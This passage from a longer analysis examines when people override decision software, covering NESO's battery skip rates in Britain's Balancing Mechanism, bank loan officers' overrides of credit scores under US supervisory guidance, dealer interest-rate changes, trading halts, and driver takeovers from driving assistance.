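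Software trained on people's departures may learn their mistakes too. A system that copied the Shanghai couriers would send everyone to the nearest stop. Amazon's ratings were one safeguard, because entrants' models had to match good routes, not just typical ones. Comparing staff with one another is another check. If every driver who works an area avoids the same street at eight in the morning, there is probably a reason that the software should account for. If only one driver avoids it, she may be doing so out of habit, or she may be the only one who has noticed the school traffic.

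Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest restricting departures instead, by showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, including the computed best one. Couriers would keep some control but couldn't make a disastrous choice. The researchers say this needs testing, and it would sometimes block useful departures. A courier who remembers that an office closes at five couldn't go there in time if the office wasn't among the options on her screen.

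## Electricity control rooms and energy trading

When drivers and store managers depart from what software tells them to do, the records mostly stay in private company logs. But NESO, which balances Great Britain's electricity supply, publishes data showing whether its control room used the cheapest power available in each five-minute period. It introduced this measure in December 2024, after battery owners had complained for more than a year that engineers kept passing over their batteries for more expensive gas plants.

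Companies trade electricity in advance on the wholesale market and tell NESO how much each power station or battery plans to produce. These plans never match demand exactly, so NESO adjusts them through the Balancing Mechanism, a market that runs for every half-hour of the day. Owners submit offers, their prices for producing more, and bids, their prices for producing less. A battery can do either, by discharging or charging. The merit order ranks the available units from cheapest to most expensive, and a control room that follows it uses them in that order until it has enough.

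An older system, SORT, advises engineers zone by zone. The newer Open Balancing Platform, which NESO launched in December 2023, works out instructions for batteries and small units and can send hundreds of them with one command. Engineers can still depart from the merit order to keep the system secure, to work around a full power line or a unit that can't change its output fast enough, or to reduce the cost of the whole day.

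### A skip with two units

Suppose the control room needs an extra 10 megawatt-hours (MWh). A battery offers them at £90 per MWh and a gas plant at £120. If the engineer instructs the gas plant, NESO skips the battery and pays £1,200 instead of £900. The cheapest choice would have taken all 10 MWh from the battery, so the skip rate for that period is 100 per cent.

Now suppose the battery holds only 10 MWh and can't recharge before the evening, when the control room will need another 10 MWh and the next cheapest unit will charge £200 per MWh. Using the battery first costs £900 now and £2,000 in the evening. Using gas first costs £1,200 now and £900 in the evening, so the skip saves £800 over the day. NESO still counts it as a skip, and confirms in its *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* that its method makes no exception for batteries that engineers hold back for later.

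The engineer has to choose before she knows the evening price. If it will be either £200 or £100, holding the battery back saves £80 per MWh at the higher price and loses £20 at the lower one. The threshold formula used for lorries leaving a depot also applies here, so she should hold the battery back whenever the chance of the higher price is above 20 per cent.

The skip rate doesn't record whether the engineer followed the software, so it may include decisions that weren't overrides, and it misses some that were.

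| | Engineer follows the software | Engineer chooses another unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommends the cheapest unit** | No skip | Override and skip |
| **Software recommends a dearer unit** | Skip without an override | Override, and no skip if the new choice is the cheapest |

NESO's zones can cause skips without any override. The operator groups units into zones, including North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, to manage the workload and suit its dispatch algorithm. Each unit belongs to only one zone. If the control room meets a need from the North zone, an engineer may follow the advice exactly and use the cheapest unit there while a cheaper one in the Battery zone goes unused.

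The work of sending instructions also affects which units engineers choose. An engineer who needs 100 megawatts can send one instruction to a gas plant or ten to small batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy after changes* reports that larger batteries used to get more work because the control room could instruct them more easily in the time it had. After NESO relaunched the function that instructs many batteries at once, a battery's size no longer predicted how much work it got, and price mattered more. Many of the earlier decisions to skip batteries were therefore probably due to the effort involved, and engineers who trusted batteries would have made them too.

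### What the skip rate leaves out

NESO developed its method for measuring the skip rate with the consultancy LCP Delta. For each five-minute period, it adds up the energy that the control room accepted for balancing and finds the cheapest available units that could have supplied the same amount. The skip rate is the share of that cheapest energy that the control room didn't use. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for an industry event, gives an example in which 11 units each offer 1 MWh and the control room needs 5 MWh. It takes the cheapest, second, fifth, sixth and ninth units. It skips the third and fourth, which are two of the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 40 per cent.

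The slides then recalculate the skip rate without two of the units. One was a skipped unit that was providing mandatory frequency response, a service in which units adjust their output automatically to keep the grid's frequency steady. The other was one of the more expensive units, which the control room had accepted to get it into position for the same service. This cuts the rate to 25 per cent, although the engineers' decisions are the same.

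The exclusions have a similar effect on the real data. In the volumes that NESO presented at the event, the control room accepted 22,600 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and skipped 14,500 before any exclusions, so the skipped volume was 64 per cent of the accepted volume. NESO then removes wind farms' offers to produce more, units behind full power lines, actions taken for reasons other than matching supply to demand, and units that need more than about half an hour's notice. That leaves 5,000 GWh accepted and 2,000 skipped, a rate of 40 per cent. Removing frequency response as well lowers the rate to about 37 per cent.

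Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since an engineer can't call on a plant that needs hours to start. But the 40 per cent figure, which is the basis of NESO's main published rate, covers only about a fifth of the energy the control room accepted. It doesn't show how engineers choose between units behind a full power line, which they often have to do on windy days in Scotland.

Some units appear available in the public data when they are not. Under old contracts, pumped-storage stations, which store energy by pumping water uphill, can keep their turbines spinning on standby. The contracts forbid NESO to publish the details, so it can't remove these units from the public figures, and they may appear as skips. The data have also contained errors. According to NESO's *Skip Rate* (2026), it reissued every dataset in May 2025 to correct inconsistencies, and again that November to fix a bug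 in how it excluded units that need long notice.

NESO estimates that the skip rate cannot fall below 21 per cent because of frequency response, limits on how fast units can change their output, and other restrictions. It describes this analysis as simplified and based on limited data. If the estimate is right, engineers and better software together could have avoided at most 11 percentage points of a 32 per cent skip rate.

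### Falling in 2025, rising in summer 2026

In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, who directs NESO's system operations, reports that the skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent that December, and attributes the fall to many improvements in data, systems and processes. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the average skip rate for batteries also fell, from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent a year later.

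| Period | All technologies | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| July 2025 | 41% | 44% |
| December 2025 | 32% | 42% |
| January to June 2026 | 31% | 38% |
| July 2026 | 39% | 44% |

The progress didn't last into the summer. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) shows the rate for all technologies rising from 30 per cent in May to 35 in June and 39 in July. The operator links the rise to low or negative prices, changing conditions and the limits of particular technologies. It thinks engineers sometimes committed slower plants early to ensure enough power and kept batteries in reserve, then needed the batteries less when conditions changed. This is the same gamble as in the two-unit example, and it may have failed on these days.

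The July figures also show why the skip rate alone can be a poor summary. The rate for batteries was the same as a year before, but the control room now uses far more of them. The energy that batteries should have supplied rose from 138 to 374 GWh, and the part the control room skipped rose from 61 to 166 GWh. Batteries accounted for about 30 per cent of all skipped energy in July 2025 and nearly 70 per cent in July 2026. For offers, the skip rate rose between June and July, but the amount of skipped energy fell because the control room needed less energy in total.

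Older figures are much higher. In July 2023, the trade body Electricity Storage Network complained that large batteries had faced an average skip rate of 80 per cent between November 2022 and May 2023. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023), which reported the letter, also cited the research firm Modo Energy's estimate of 91 per cent for 2023 alone. These figures used a different method from NESO's, and NESO lacks the data to recalculate them with its own, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent drop from 80 to 49 per cent was real. Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) put the battery energy skipped in January 2025 alone at between 56 and 213 GWh, depending on the method.

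### NESO's search for causes

In August 2025, NESO began a project to find out why skips happen, with help from the consultancy Baringa. Workshops and early data analysis produced 38 hypotheses, and the project went on to investigate 25. The analysts looked for correlations with the skip rate, tested whether earlier values of one measure helped to predict later values of another, and compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models. The results appeared in NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, after the work finished in April 2026. It grades each suspected cause on this scale:

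| Measure | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the skip rate | Under 0.5% | 0.5–2% | Over 2% |
| Share of skipped or out-of-order energy affected | Under 1% | 1–5% | Over 5% |
| Correlation | Under 0.3 | 0.3–0.7 | Over 0.7 |

The grades depend partly on judgement when several measures apply. A "strong" cause can also be fairly small, since something that affects 6 per cent of skipped energy qualifies. The main results were:

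| Grade | Suspected causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Counting units that provide frequency response as available; contracts for reserve power; skips in one zone because of dearer choices in another |
| Moderate | Errors in wind forecasts; SORT's advice; features of the Open Balancing Platform; broken communication links with units; keeping capacity free before the evening peak |
| Weak | Individual engineers' decisions; difficult system conditions; errors in demand forecasts; how fast units can change output |

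Two of the three strong causes involve capacity that was not really available. Suppose NESO pays a battery to stand ready in case a large power station fails. The battery's low offer makes it look like the best choice for ordinary balancing, but an engineer who used it would have to replace the reserve. If the battery is counted as skipped, we can infer little about the engineer's judgement. NESO has already changed its method of counting skips for frequency response, and plans to exclude units with certain reserve contracts.

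The weak grade for individual decisions does not show that engineers' judgement hardly matters, because it came from comparing engineers with one another. NESO found a weak relationship between skips and an engineer's total experience, and a moderate one for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, and warned that both had clear limitations. The moderate result may be partly noise, because an average over ten shifts varies more by chance than one over 100. A more serious problem is that comparing engineers can only reveal habits that differ between them. If they all routinely kept batteries back before the evening peak, their skip rates would be similar, and the test would show almost no effect of individual discretion.

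NESO's other results suggest that shared practices do matter. It classes both the zones and the practice of keeping capacity free before the peak as "operational discretion", grading the first strong and the second moderate. A skip caused by the zones results partly from how the software and the control room divide the work, so the label doesn't show whether a person, the software or the organisation is responsible.

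Some grades changed during the work. In January 2026, the analysts graded the need to replace energy from wind farms that NESO had turned down as a weak cause and intended to reject it. By April they graded it as moderate and needing more investigation. Creating spare capacity went from moderate to weak after more detailed modelling suggested that the original correlation was spurious. When the analysts examined many causes together, the results were inconclusive.

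The rise in skips in summer 2026 is also hard to explain from the list. The average error in NESO's day-ahead demand forecast was 813 megawatts in July, compared with a five-year average of 525, but the project had found no measurable relationship between these errors and skips. It did link wind forecasts to skips, but those were more accurate than usual that month.

### Objections from the battery industry

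NESO assesses its own skip rate. It chose the definition of a skip with its consultants, supplied the data and graded the causes, and it reports the results to its regulator, Ofgem. It therefore has an interest in finding fault with the measure, since each new exclusion can lower the rate without changing any instructions. But NESO also lists its own software and zones among the causes, and one of its planned changes would put some wind farms' offers back into the count.

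Outside checks have been limited. NESO estimated that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5 per cent of the cost of balancing energy in the market. LCP Delta reviewed this estimate, taking NESO's prices and volumes as correct, and agreed that it was probably too high because it ignores how using a battery now affects what is available later. In a 2023 letter, the Electricity Storage Network put the cost of skips at about £150 million, which would be roughly £21 million a month if it covered the same seven months as the skip rate. The two estimates concern different years, use different methods and come from parties with opposite interests.

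Current's *NESO publishes plan to improve battery skip rates* reports that the Battery Storage Coalition, a group of developers, argued in a 2024 open letter that skips discouraged investment and raised bills. Many companies have since asked for batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants. In *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, Dyke (2026) set an average target of 30 per cent across all technologies for the first half of 2026, but declined to set one for each technology. NESO missed the target by one percentage point. The control room can meet a single target by skipping gas plants less often, without changing how it treats batteries. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the rate for large gas plants fell from 38 to 26 per cent, while the rate for batteries didn't change.

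Another objection came from a participant in NESO's January forum, who argued that if engineers keep batteries back in case they need them later, NESO should buy more reserve in advance. The battery's owner would then be paid for waiting. Under the present arrangement, the engineer's caution may be sensible for the grid, but the owner bears the cost.

Modo Energy, which sells research on battery markets, thinks NESO is passing over batteries more often. Its *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that batteries offered more than twice as much extra output in summer 2026 as a year earlier, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount as the year before. Its *ME BESS GB* (2026) found that NESO accepted 5 per cent of competitively priced battery offers in August, down from 12 per cent a year before, even though the offers undercut gas by £35 per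 MWh.

NESO's July figures imply that it accepted about 55 per cent of such offers. One month's difference can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, so the two organisations are probably counting different offers as available. They may also disagree about the trend partly because they emphasise different sides of the market. By NESO's method, batteries should have provided 374 GWh in July, of which 263 GWh were bids, mostly to charge or stop discharging. Modo's complaint is about offers. NESO could be using batteries much more than before to absorb power but hardly more to supply it.

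### When the cheapest choice costs more

Engineers sometimes skip batteries because following the merit order would reward their owners for selling the same energy repeatedly. Suppose the owner of a battery in Scotland sells 10 MWh for a certain half-hour at £100 per MWh, but the power line to the south is full. The owner bids £70, offering to pay NESO £70 per MWh not to produce. NESO accepts and buys replacement power south of the line at £130 per MWh, so its net cost is £600. The owner has made £300, still has the energy, and sells it again for the next half-hour. If this happens for three half-hours in a row, NESO's net cost is £1,800.

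A gas plant behind the same line has a worse bid, £60. Turning the plant down instead costs NESO £700 in the first half-hour, but the battery then discharges as planned and has nothing left to sell. Skipping the battery costs £100 more at the time but saves £1,100 by the end.

The industry calls this repetitive re-trading. NESO's market monitors estimate that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to costs in 2025 (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026, *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*). Skips in ordinary balancing cost about £35 million over the year by NESO's own estimate, which is probably too high. Keeping to the merit order in the wrong place therefore seems to have cost more than departing from it elsewhere.

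Kirk Wilson and colleagues call the owners' behaviour rational given the incentives, rather than malicious. Critchley (2026), in *UK*, reports that the trade union Prospect is more critical, arguing that the arrangement benefits private investors at the expense of other energy consumers. He also notes that licence rules limit how much profit an owner can make from a full power line.

In their slides, Kirk Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent control room decisions leave battery owners uncertain. Engineers apparently differ in how they respond to re-trading, although the search for causes found this sort of difference between individuals to be weak. The two findings are compatible because the search covered only ordinary balancing and left out choices behind full power lines.

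NESO's preferred short-term remedies would replace some of this judgement with a rule. Engineers would turn down power stations before batteries when both are behind a line that limits exports, possibly with an exception for batteries whose operators want to charge them. Another proposal would add the expected cost of re-trading to the prices that engineers see. This would fit the problem better, because the merit order leaves out a cost that some engineers already allow for, much as the supermarket's ordering software left out the work of filling shelves. NESO passed over this option, saying its current technology can't predict how the market will behave in real time. A consultation on the shortlist is due to open on 29 October 2026.

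### Changing the forecast instead of the choice

Grid operators can also override software by changing its inputs. In California, they can manually adjust the demand forecast that the market software uses. They can also issue an "exceptional dispatch", an instruction to a particular plant that is not part of the software's solution.

An exceptional dispatch resembles a skip, because a person has replaced the software's choice of plant with another. A forecast adjustment instead changes the demand figure the software uses to choose plants. Suppose the software expects demand of 30,000 megawatts and an operator raises the figure to 31,000 because she doubts the evening forecast. The software then picks the cheapest plants that can supply 31,000. Her adjustment changes the output of many plants and probably raises the price, but a measure like NESO's would show no skips because every plant still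 runs in order of price.

As with planners' sales forecasts, comparing the original and adjusted figures with actual demand would show which was more accurate, but not whether the operator was wrong to add 1,000 megawatts as a safety margin.

Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a plan for Britain in which, from April 2026, engineers set the limits on full power lines and software chooses the units within them. Skips behind those lines should become rarer if the software works well, and more of the engineers' influence will come from how cautiously they set the limits.

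### Overriding the software that writes the bids

The batteries' owners face the same problem when they sell. Many use software that decides when to charge and what price to ask, and a trader can change its bids. Whether she should depends partly on which offers the control room accepts. Suppose the software can sell a battery's energy on the wholesale market now for £100 per MWh, or offer it to NESO for the evening at £160. If NESO doesn't accept, the energy will fetch £80 later. If £160 is the cheapest offer and the software is set up to treat the cheapest offer as certain to be accepted, it will wait for the evening. A trader who thinks the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent should override it and sell now.

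If Modo's figure of 5 per cent applied to an offer like hers, waiting would be worth only £84 on average. Her override would then correct the bidding software's assumption about how people in the control room behave, rather than show distrust of its price forecasts, and the engineers' skips would have caused an override in a different company. Battery owners have moved towards the wholesale market. According to Modo Energy, in August 2026 batteries commonly charged through the Balancing Mechanism and sold the energy wholesale, where their revenues were the highest since September 2021.

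Public bid data show the final price an owner submitted but not whether a person or a program chose it. Australia's national electricity market also requires companies to give a reason when they change a bid after the deadline. These reasons could help distinguish a trader who knew about a faulty inverter from one who disliked the software's price. But "change in the price forecast" might describe a trader's hunch or an automatic update by the software, and companies that know the regulator may check their reasons will word them carefully. Counting overrides would also require the software's original proposed bid, which the owner's system may have but the market operator has no need to collect.

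## Lending and trading staff who overrule models

Most lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repaid, so they can check their staff's overrides without running an experiment, but only when the override led to a loan.

Many banks rank applicants with a credit score, which summarises how likely each is to repay. The bank sets a cut-off and normally lends only to people who score at or above it. Approving someone below the cut-off is a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is a high-side override. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, recommended measuring the two separately, each as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off.

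Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 6,000 of them score above the cut-off. Staff refuse 120 of those 6,000, a high-side override rate of 2 per cent, and approve 400 of the 4,000 below the cut-off, a low-side rate of 10 per cent. The overall rate of 5.2 per cent does not show that most of these overrides favour the applicant.

### Approvals below the cut-off

Suppose the scores of those 400 low-side borrowers imply that 20 per cent, or 80 people, will default, but only 48 have done so two years later. Chance alone would seldom change the number of defaults by more than about 16, so the staff probably knew something that the score left out. The OCC gives the example of an applicant who keeps large deposits at the bank.

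The bank should first check whether the score overestimated the risk of default for all borrowers. If it predicted that 5 per cent of borrowers above the cut-off would default, and only 3 per cent did, then they defaulted 60 per cent as often as predicted, the same as the borrowers staff approved below the cut-off. The staff's choices would have been no better than a random selection of low scorers.

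The reverse can happen in a bad year. In the OCC's illustration, a score of 200 at first means 60 good accounts for each bad one and later only 30, although the score still ranks applicants correctly. If the odds halved like this for the low-side group, its expected default rate would rise from 20 to 33 per cent. Staff whose approvals defaulted 25 per cent of the time would seem to have done worse than the 20 per cent the score first predicted, even though they had picked well.

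Staff can also do better than the score and still lose the bank money. If the bank earns £900 on a loan that is repaid and loses £8,100 on a default, it breaks even when 10 per cent of borrowers default. At 12 per cent, the 400 loans lose £72,000 in total, so the staff approved too many people even though they had useful information.

Sorting the approvals by reason might show which were worth making. The OCC distinguished overrides that follow a special bank policy from those based on information missing from the score and those based on "gut feeling". Policy overrides don't reflect an officer's own judgement. If management decides to lend to all employees of a big corporate client, for example, officers who comply will raise the low-side rate. If officers gave their reasons honestly, and the overrides based on missing information did well while those based on gut feeling didn't, the bank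 could add that information to the score and discourage hunches.

### Refusals above the cut-off

The bank can't make the same check on the 120 applicants it refused. If their scores implied a 4 per cent default rate, about five would have defaulted and 115 would have repaid. The bank's records would look the same whether staff had spotted 120 frauds or turned away 115 good customers. Fear of blame also encourages staff to refuse applicants the model would approve.

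Banks need to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, because a new score built only from accepted customers would be skewed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, describes the usual solution, "reject inferencing", in *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of an examination manual dated March 2007. The bank makes assumptions about how these people would have performed, since lending to them just to improve the model would cost too much.

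Reject inference can't settle whether the staff were right. If the bank assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same score, it assumes that its staff knew nothing extra. If it assumes that refused applicants would have repaid less often, it credits staff with knowledge that nobody has tested.

Cost is less of an obstacle to an experiment on high-side overrides, because the score rates these applicants as good risks. Suppose the bank lends to 30 of the 120, picked at random. It should see about one default if the score is right, and about six if one in five of these people is a bad risk. In the second case the test would cost about £27,000. The bank would have to leave out anyone whom staff refused on evidence of fraud.

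Overrides can also make the next version of the score less accurate. The FDIC warns that they can seriously compromise a bank's checks on its model. The default rate among the 400 low-side borrowers was only 12 per cent partly because staff had chosen people they knew something favourable about. If the bank treats them as typical low scorers when it builds a new model, the model will underestimate the risk of other low scorers.

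### Applicants in the middle

Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, such as the OCC's example of 190 to 210, and send applicants inside it to an analyst. These banks commonly left the band out of their override figures. The OCC called the omission inappropriate and told them to measure overrides from the upper limit, 210.

The difference can be large. Suppose 2,000 applicants score below 190 and staff approve 40 of them, while 1,000 fall inside the band and analysts approve 500. The bank's low-side rate is 2 per cent, but the OCC's method gives 540 out of 3,000, or 18 per cent. An analyst in the band isn't really overruling anything, because the bank designed the system to refer these cases to her, much as a driverless car refers some decisions to a remote worker. Still, the OCC had a good reason to want these cases counted, because they show how well the score and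 the analysts judge marginal applicants, where the bank most needs that information.

### Car dealers who changed the interest rate

Staff can override the price of a loan as well as the decision to lend. At many US car dealerships, a finance manager sends the customer's application to several lenders, and each lender that accepts it replies with an interest rate. The manager can then offer the customer a different rate. If it is higher, the dealership profits from the difference.

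In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (2015), Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin studied more than 2.1 million car loans that one lender had approved from January 2009 onwards. Where the car maker wasn't subsidising the interest rate, dealers changed it 60 per cent of the time. They raised it about twice as often as they cut it.

To judge these changes, the researchers had to estimate how customers would have responded to the original rates. Simply comparing rates with acceptances would understate how much the rate matters, because dealers may charge more to customers they sense are keen, who may accept anyway. The researchers corrected for this by using the average rates for similar loans in other regions, which can't reflect what a dealer noticed about a particular customer. For the least risky borrowers, the simple estimate was that a 1 per cent rise in the rate (from 5 to 5.05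 per cent, say) cut acceptances by 0.4 per cent. The corrected estimate was 1.1 per cent.

On the corrected figures, the lender would have earned 9 to 11 per cent less if dealers had kept to its rates. The dealers did best with the safest borrowers, whose rates they raised by 14 per cent on average. They cut rates for the riskiest borrowers by 6 per cent, and profit on these loans would have been about 2 per cent higher at the lender's own rates. One explanation the researchers offer is that the lender had raised these rates to allow for default, but dealers cut them because they didn't bear that risk directly.

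The researchers then calculated which rates would have maximised the lender's expected profit. These rates would have earned the lender 20 per cent more than it made. Letting dealers adjust them would have added only another 0.65 percentage points. The overrides seem to have been valuable mainly because the price list was poor. Phillips told Columbia Business School that salespeople's negotiating can add a lot when a firm hasn't set its prices intelligently to begin with.

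The 20 per cent comes from a calculation, and nobody has tested it on customers. The researchers used versions of the same model to set the prices and to predict how customers would react, so any errors in the model probably make the gain look bigger. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, which sells pricing software to lenders. The estimate of what the dealers added depends on the same model, though the researchers found some support for their method in data from an online lender that allowed no negotiation. Their correction made almost no difference there, as one would expect if no dealer was adjusting the rates.

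The override rate depends on what one counts. In a 2013 conference presentation on the same car loans, *The Effects of Field Price Discretion on Credit Pricing and Risk*, Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin report that the final rate differed from the list rate in 81 per cent of all approvals. The higher figure probably includes the subsidised loans, whose promotional rates dealers had very little authority to change.

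### What staff are paid for

The presentation also covers a Canadian lender that made unsecured personal loans. Its list rate depended only on the size of the loan and the customer's risk band, and staff changed it for 54 per cent of approvals. Here staff discretion reduced profit by about 1.4 per cent.

The staff gave bigger discounts to loyal customers, those who had been with the bank longer or used more of its products. But these customers were less sensitive to price and would often have accepted the higher rate. The staff weren't using private information, since the bank already knew who these customers were and could have included loyalty in its list prices.

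| | US car lender | Canadian personal lender |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the final rate | Car dealers | The lender's sales staff |
| What they gained | Profit from higher rates | Rewards mainly for volume and promoter score |
| Effect of discretion on profit | +10.6% | −1.4% |
| Loss rate without discretion | 2.31% | 0.18% |
| Actual loss rate | 2.23% | 0.18% |

A promoter score measures how willing customers are to recommend the company. Phillips and colleagues sum up the lesson as "Follow the money," since staff whose pay depends on volume and recommendations have an obvious reason to give discounts to people who already like the bank.

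Two lenders are too few to prove that incentives caused the difference, and they also differed in country, type of loan and sales staff. The Canadian bank's profit figure may also leave out some benefits, since a loyal customer who gets a discount might keep her mortgage there. The incentive explanation still fits other evidence, including evidence from the small-business lender whose loan officers added less to profit when their own interests interfered.

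The dealers' gain also came partly at their customers' expense. In *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found that many car buyers respond substantially less to finance charges than to the price of the vehicle, which a dealer can exploit by raising the interest rate. That may be good for the lender, but it doesn't show that the dealer can predict repayment better than a model.

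### Overrides and discrimination

Discretion also lets prejudice affect decisions. Phillips and colleagues mention several class-action lawsuits against car lenders whose pricing allegedly discriminated against protected groups such as women or minorities. A score can also be unfair, but two people with identical data get the same score, while an officer who overrides it may treat them differently.

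The OCC told its examiners to compare people with similar scores. If 200 men and 200 women scored just below the cut-off, and officers approved 30 of the men but only 10 of the women, the examiners would check whether the refused women were as well qualified as the approved men. If the approved women later defaulted much less often than the approved men, officers had probably held women to a higher standard.

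The overall override rate is a poor way to find this. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, answered a question about a rumoured guideline that examiners would look for discrimination once overrides passed 10 per cent. It said OCC examiners were reportedly using such a figure, but the written procedures didn't include it. In the example, the 40 approvals could be 1 per cent of all applicants below the cut-off, which would keep the bank well under 10 per cent. Another bank might exceed the figure by approving 15 per cent of low scorers because of their savings, without favouring anyone.

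### Supervisors' warnings about overrides

Bank supervisors have at different times treated a high override rate as a sign of undisciplined staff and as a sign of a bad model. In 1997 the OCC was mostly worried about the staff. It told banks to set maximum override rates and to phase out overrides that they couldn't show to be effective. The FDIC's manual similarly describes a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off. Both accept that rates may rise for a while after a bank introduces a new system, until people gain confidence in it.

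The emphasis changed in April 2011, when the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued joint guidance on models of all kinds, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The agencies described overrides as an indication that "in some respect" a model isn't working as intended or has limitations (OCC, 2011). They told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. They also said that a model often needs revising if the override rate is high or if overriding consistently improves results.

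The second sign is much better than the first, because staff who override at random can also have a high rate, and rebuilding the model wouldn't fix that. If overrides consistently improve results, staff either have information the model lacks or use the same information better, and the bank may be able to build that into the model. Lenders can apply this test directly only to low-side overrides, so a bank that followed the guidance carefully could learn a lot about officers who approve loans the model would reject, but almost nothing about officers who refuse loans it would approve.

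The 2011 guidance also identifies deliberate caution as a cause of overrides. Modellers often add a safety margin to their estimates, and the regulators warned that too much caution can lead users to discount the results. Suppose a bank's model raises every predicted default rate by a quarter, so that a true 8 per cent appears as 10. Officers who know this will start approving applicants just below the cut-off. They may be right to do so, but their overrides would largely disappear if the modellers removed the margin.

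### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the change also withdrew the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't contain the word "override".

Some of the remaining guidance could still cover overrides. The agencies recommend comparing a model's output with real outcomes and using feedback from the people who work with it. They also mention documentation as a way to track "exceptions". But they no longer explicitly tell banks to ask why staff overrule a model and whether they were right.

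The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

The new definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A statistical credit score is still a model. But if a bank's software automatically refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years because a manager chose that rule, an officer who approves such a person is overriding an automated decision that the guidance doesn't cover.

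The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, but it still applies to other kinds of AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, points out that agentic systems often contain traditional models, which makes it harder to tell what the guidance covers. For example, an AI agent might collect an applicant's documents, run an ordinary credit score and recommend a refusal. If a loan officer then approved the loan because the agent had misread a payslip, the bank would have to decide whether she had overridden the agent or the score. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

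MathWorks' *Under SR 26-2, Misclassification Is the New Model Risk* argues that banks shouldn't take the silence on overrides as permission to stop monitoring them. It recommends that banks write down which old practices they are keeping and why. MathWorks sells software for this kind of work, so it has an interest in banks continuing it. But the article also notes that US regulators stated in 2018, and confirmed in rules in 2021, that supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

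The EU relies more on binding rules. CRA notes that the EU's requirements for banks' internal models are mandatory but apply mainly to models used to calculate capital, a narrower group than the US guidance covers. The AI Act also classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, and from December 2027 it will require human oversight and logging for them. Logs that included both the recommendation and the final decision would give European lenders a record of overrides, but would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

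### Switching off automated trading

A firm can usually switch off its share-trading software by hand. Suppose a program earns £20,000 in a normal hour but would lose £480,000 in an hour if its price data were faulty or the market were collapsing. Under the threshold formula, the head of trading should halt it whenever she thinks the chance of such a loss is above 4 per cent. Most of these halts may turn out to be needless, as with the lorries held at the depot.

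A firm can set its trading software to pause automatically when prices move beyond a limit, so that a person decides when to restart it. In a sudden fall like that of US share prices on 6 May 2010, a log that shows only when the program was off would mix these pauses with manual halts. A head of trading who keeps the program off after an automatic pause is following the safeguard. She would be overriding it if she restarted the program early. Similarly, a trader overrides a safeguard when he dismisses a warning and sends an order anyway, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

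Trading firms can work out what would have happened without an override more easily than lenders can, because market prices are still recorded after a firm stops trading. The firm can run its program on those prices and see what it would have earned. This works well for small orders in a calm market, but less well in a crash, when the program's orders might have moved prices and some might not have been filled.

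Halts can also cause the price falls that seem to justify them. Suppose ten firms do most of the buying of a share. If one stops, the others buy more and the price hardly changes. If all ten stop at once, the price falls by 5 per cent. Each firm then tests its program on the recorded prices, finds that the program would have lost money if it had kept buying, and concludes that halting was right. But the price may have fallen mainly because they all stopped, and all ten might have done better if none had.

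## Automated driving: takeovers and remote assistance

When a trading firm halts its software, its trading stops, but a driver who switches off the software steering her car has to take over while the car is moving. What her decision shows about the software depends on which of three jobs she has.

A private driver with driver assistance supervises software that steers and controls speed, and can take over at any time. A test driver supervises a prototype and takes over when the company's rules or her own judgement require it. A remote assistant works from an office and responds to queries sent by a car with nobody at the wheel. The engineering body SAE International grades the software by level. At Level 2, the person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its approved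 area and conditions.

### Drivers who take over from driver assistance

Many takeovers involve no hazard. Suppose a driver uses motorway assistance for 1,000 miles and takes over 50 times. Thirty times she is leaving the motorway, and eight times she wants to overtake a lorry sooner than the software would. Seven times the software returns control at roadworks, and five times she grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards the next lane. Only the drifting is plainly a fault, and fixing it completely would reduce her takeovers only from 50 to 45.

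A researcher with video of these drives could sort the takeovers by whether a hazard was present, but a takeover without a hazard can still be justified. A driver who has learned that the software handles merging traffic badly may take over well before a slip road, while the lane beside her is still empty. Her trust is specific in Lee and See's sense, because it varies with the situation.

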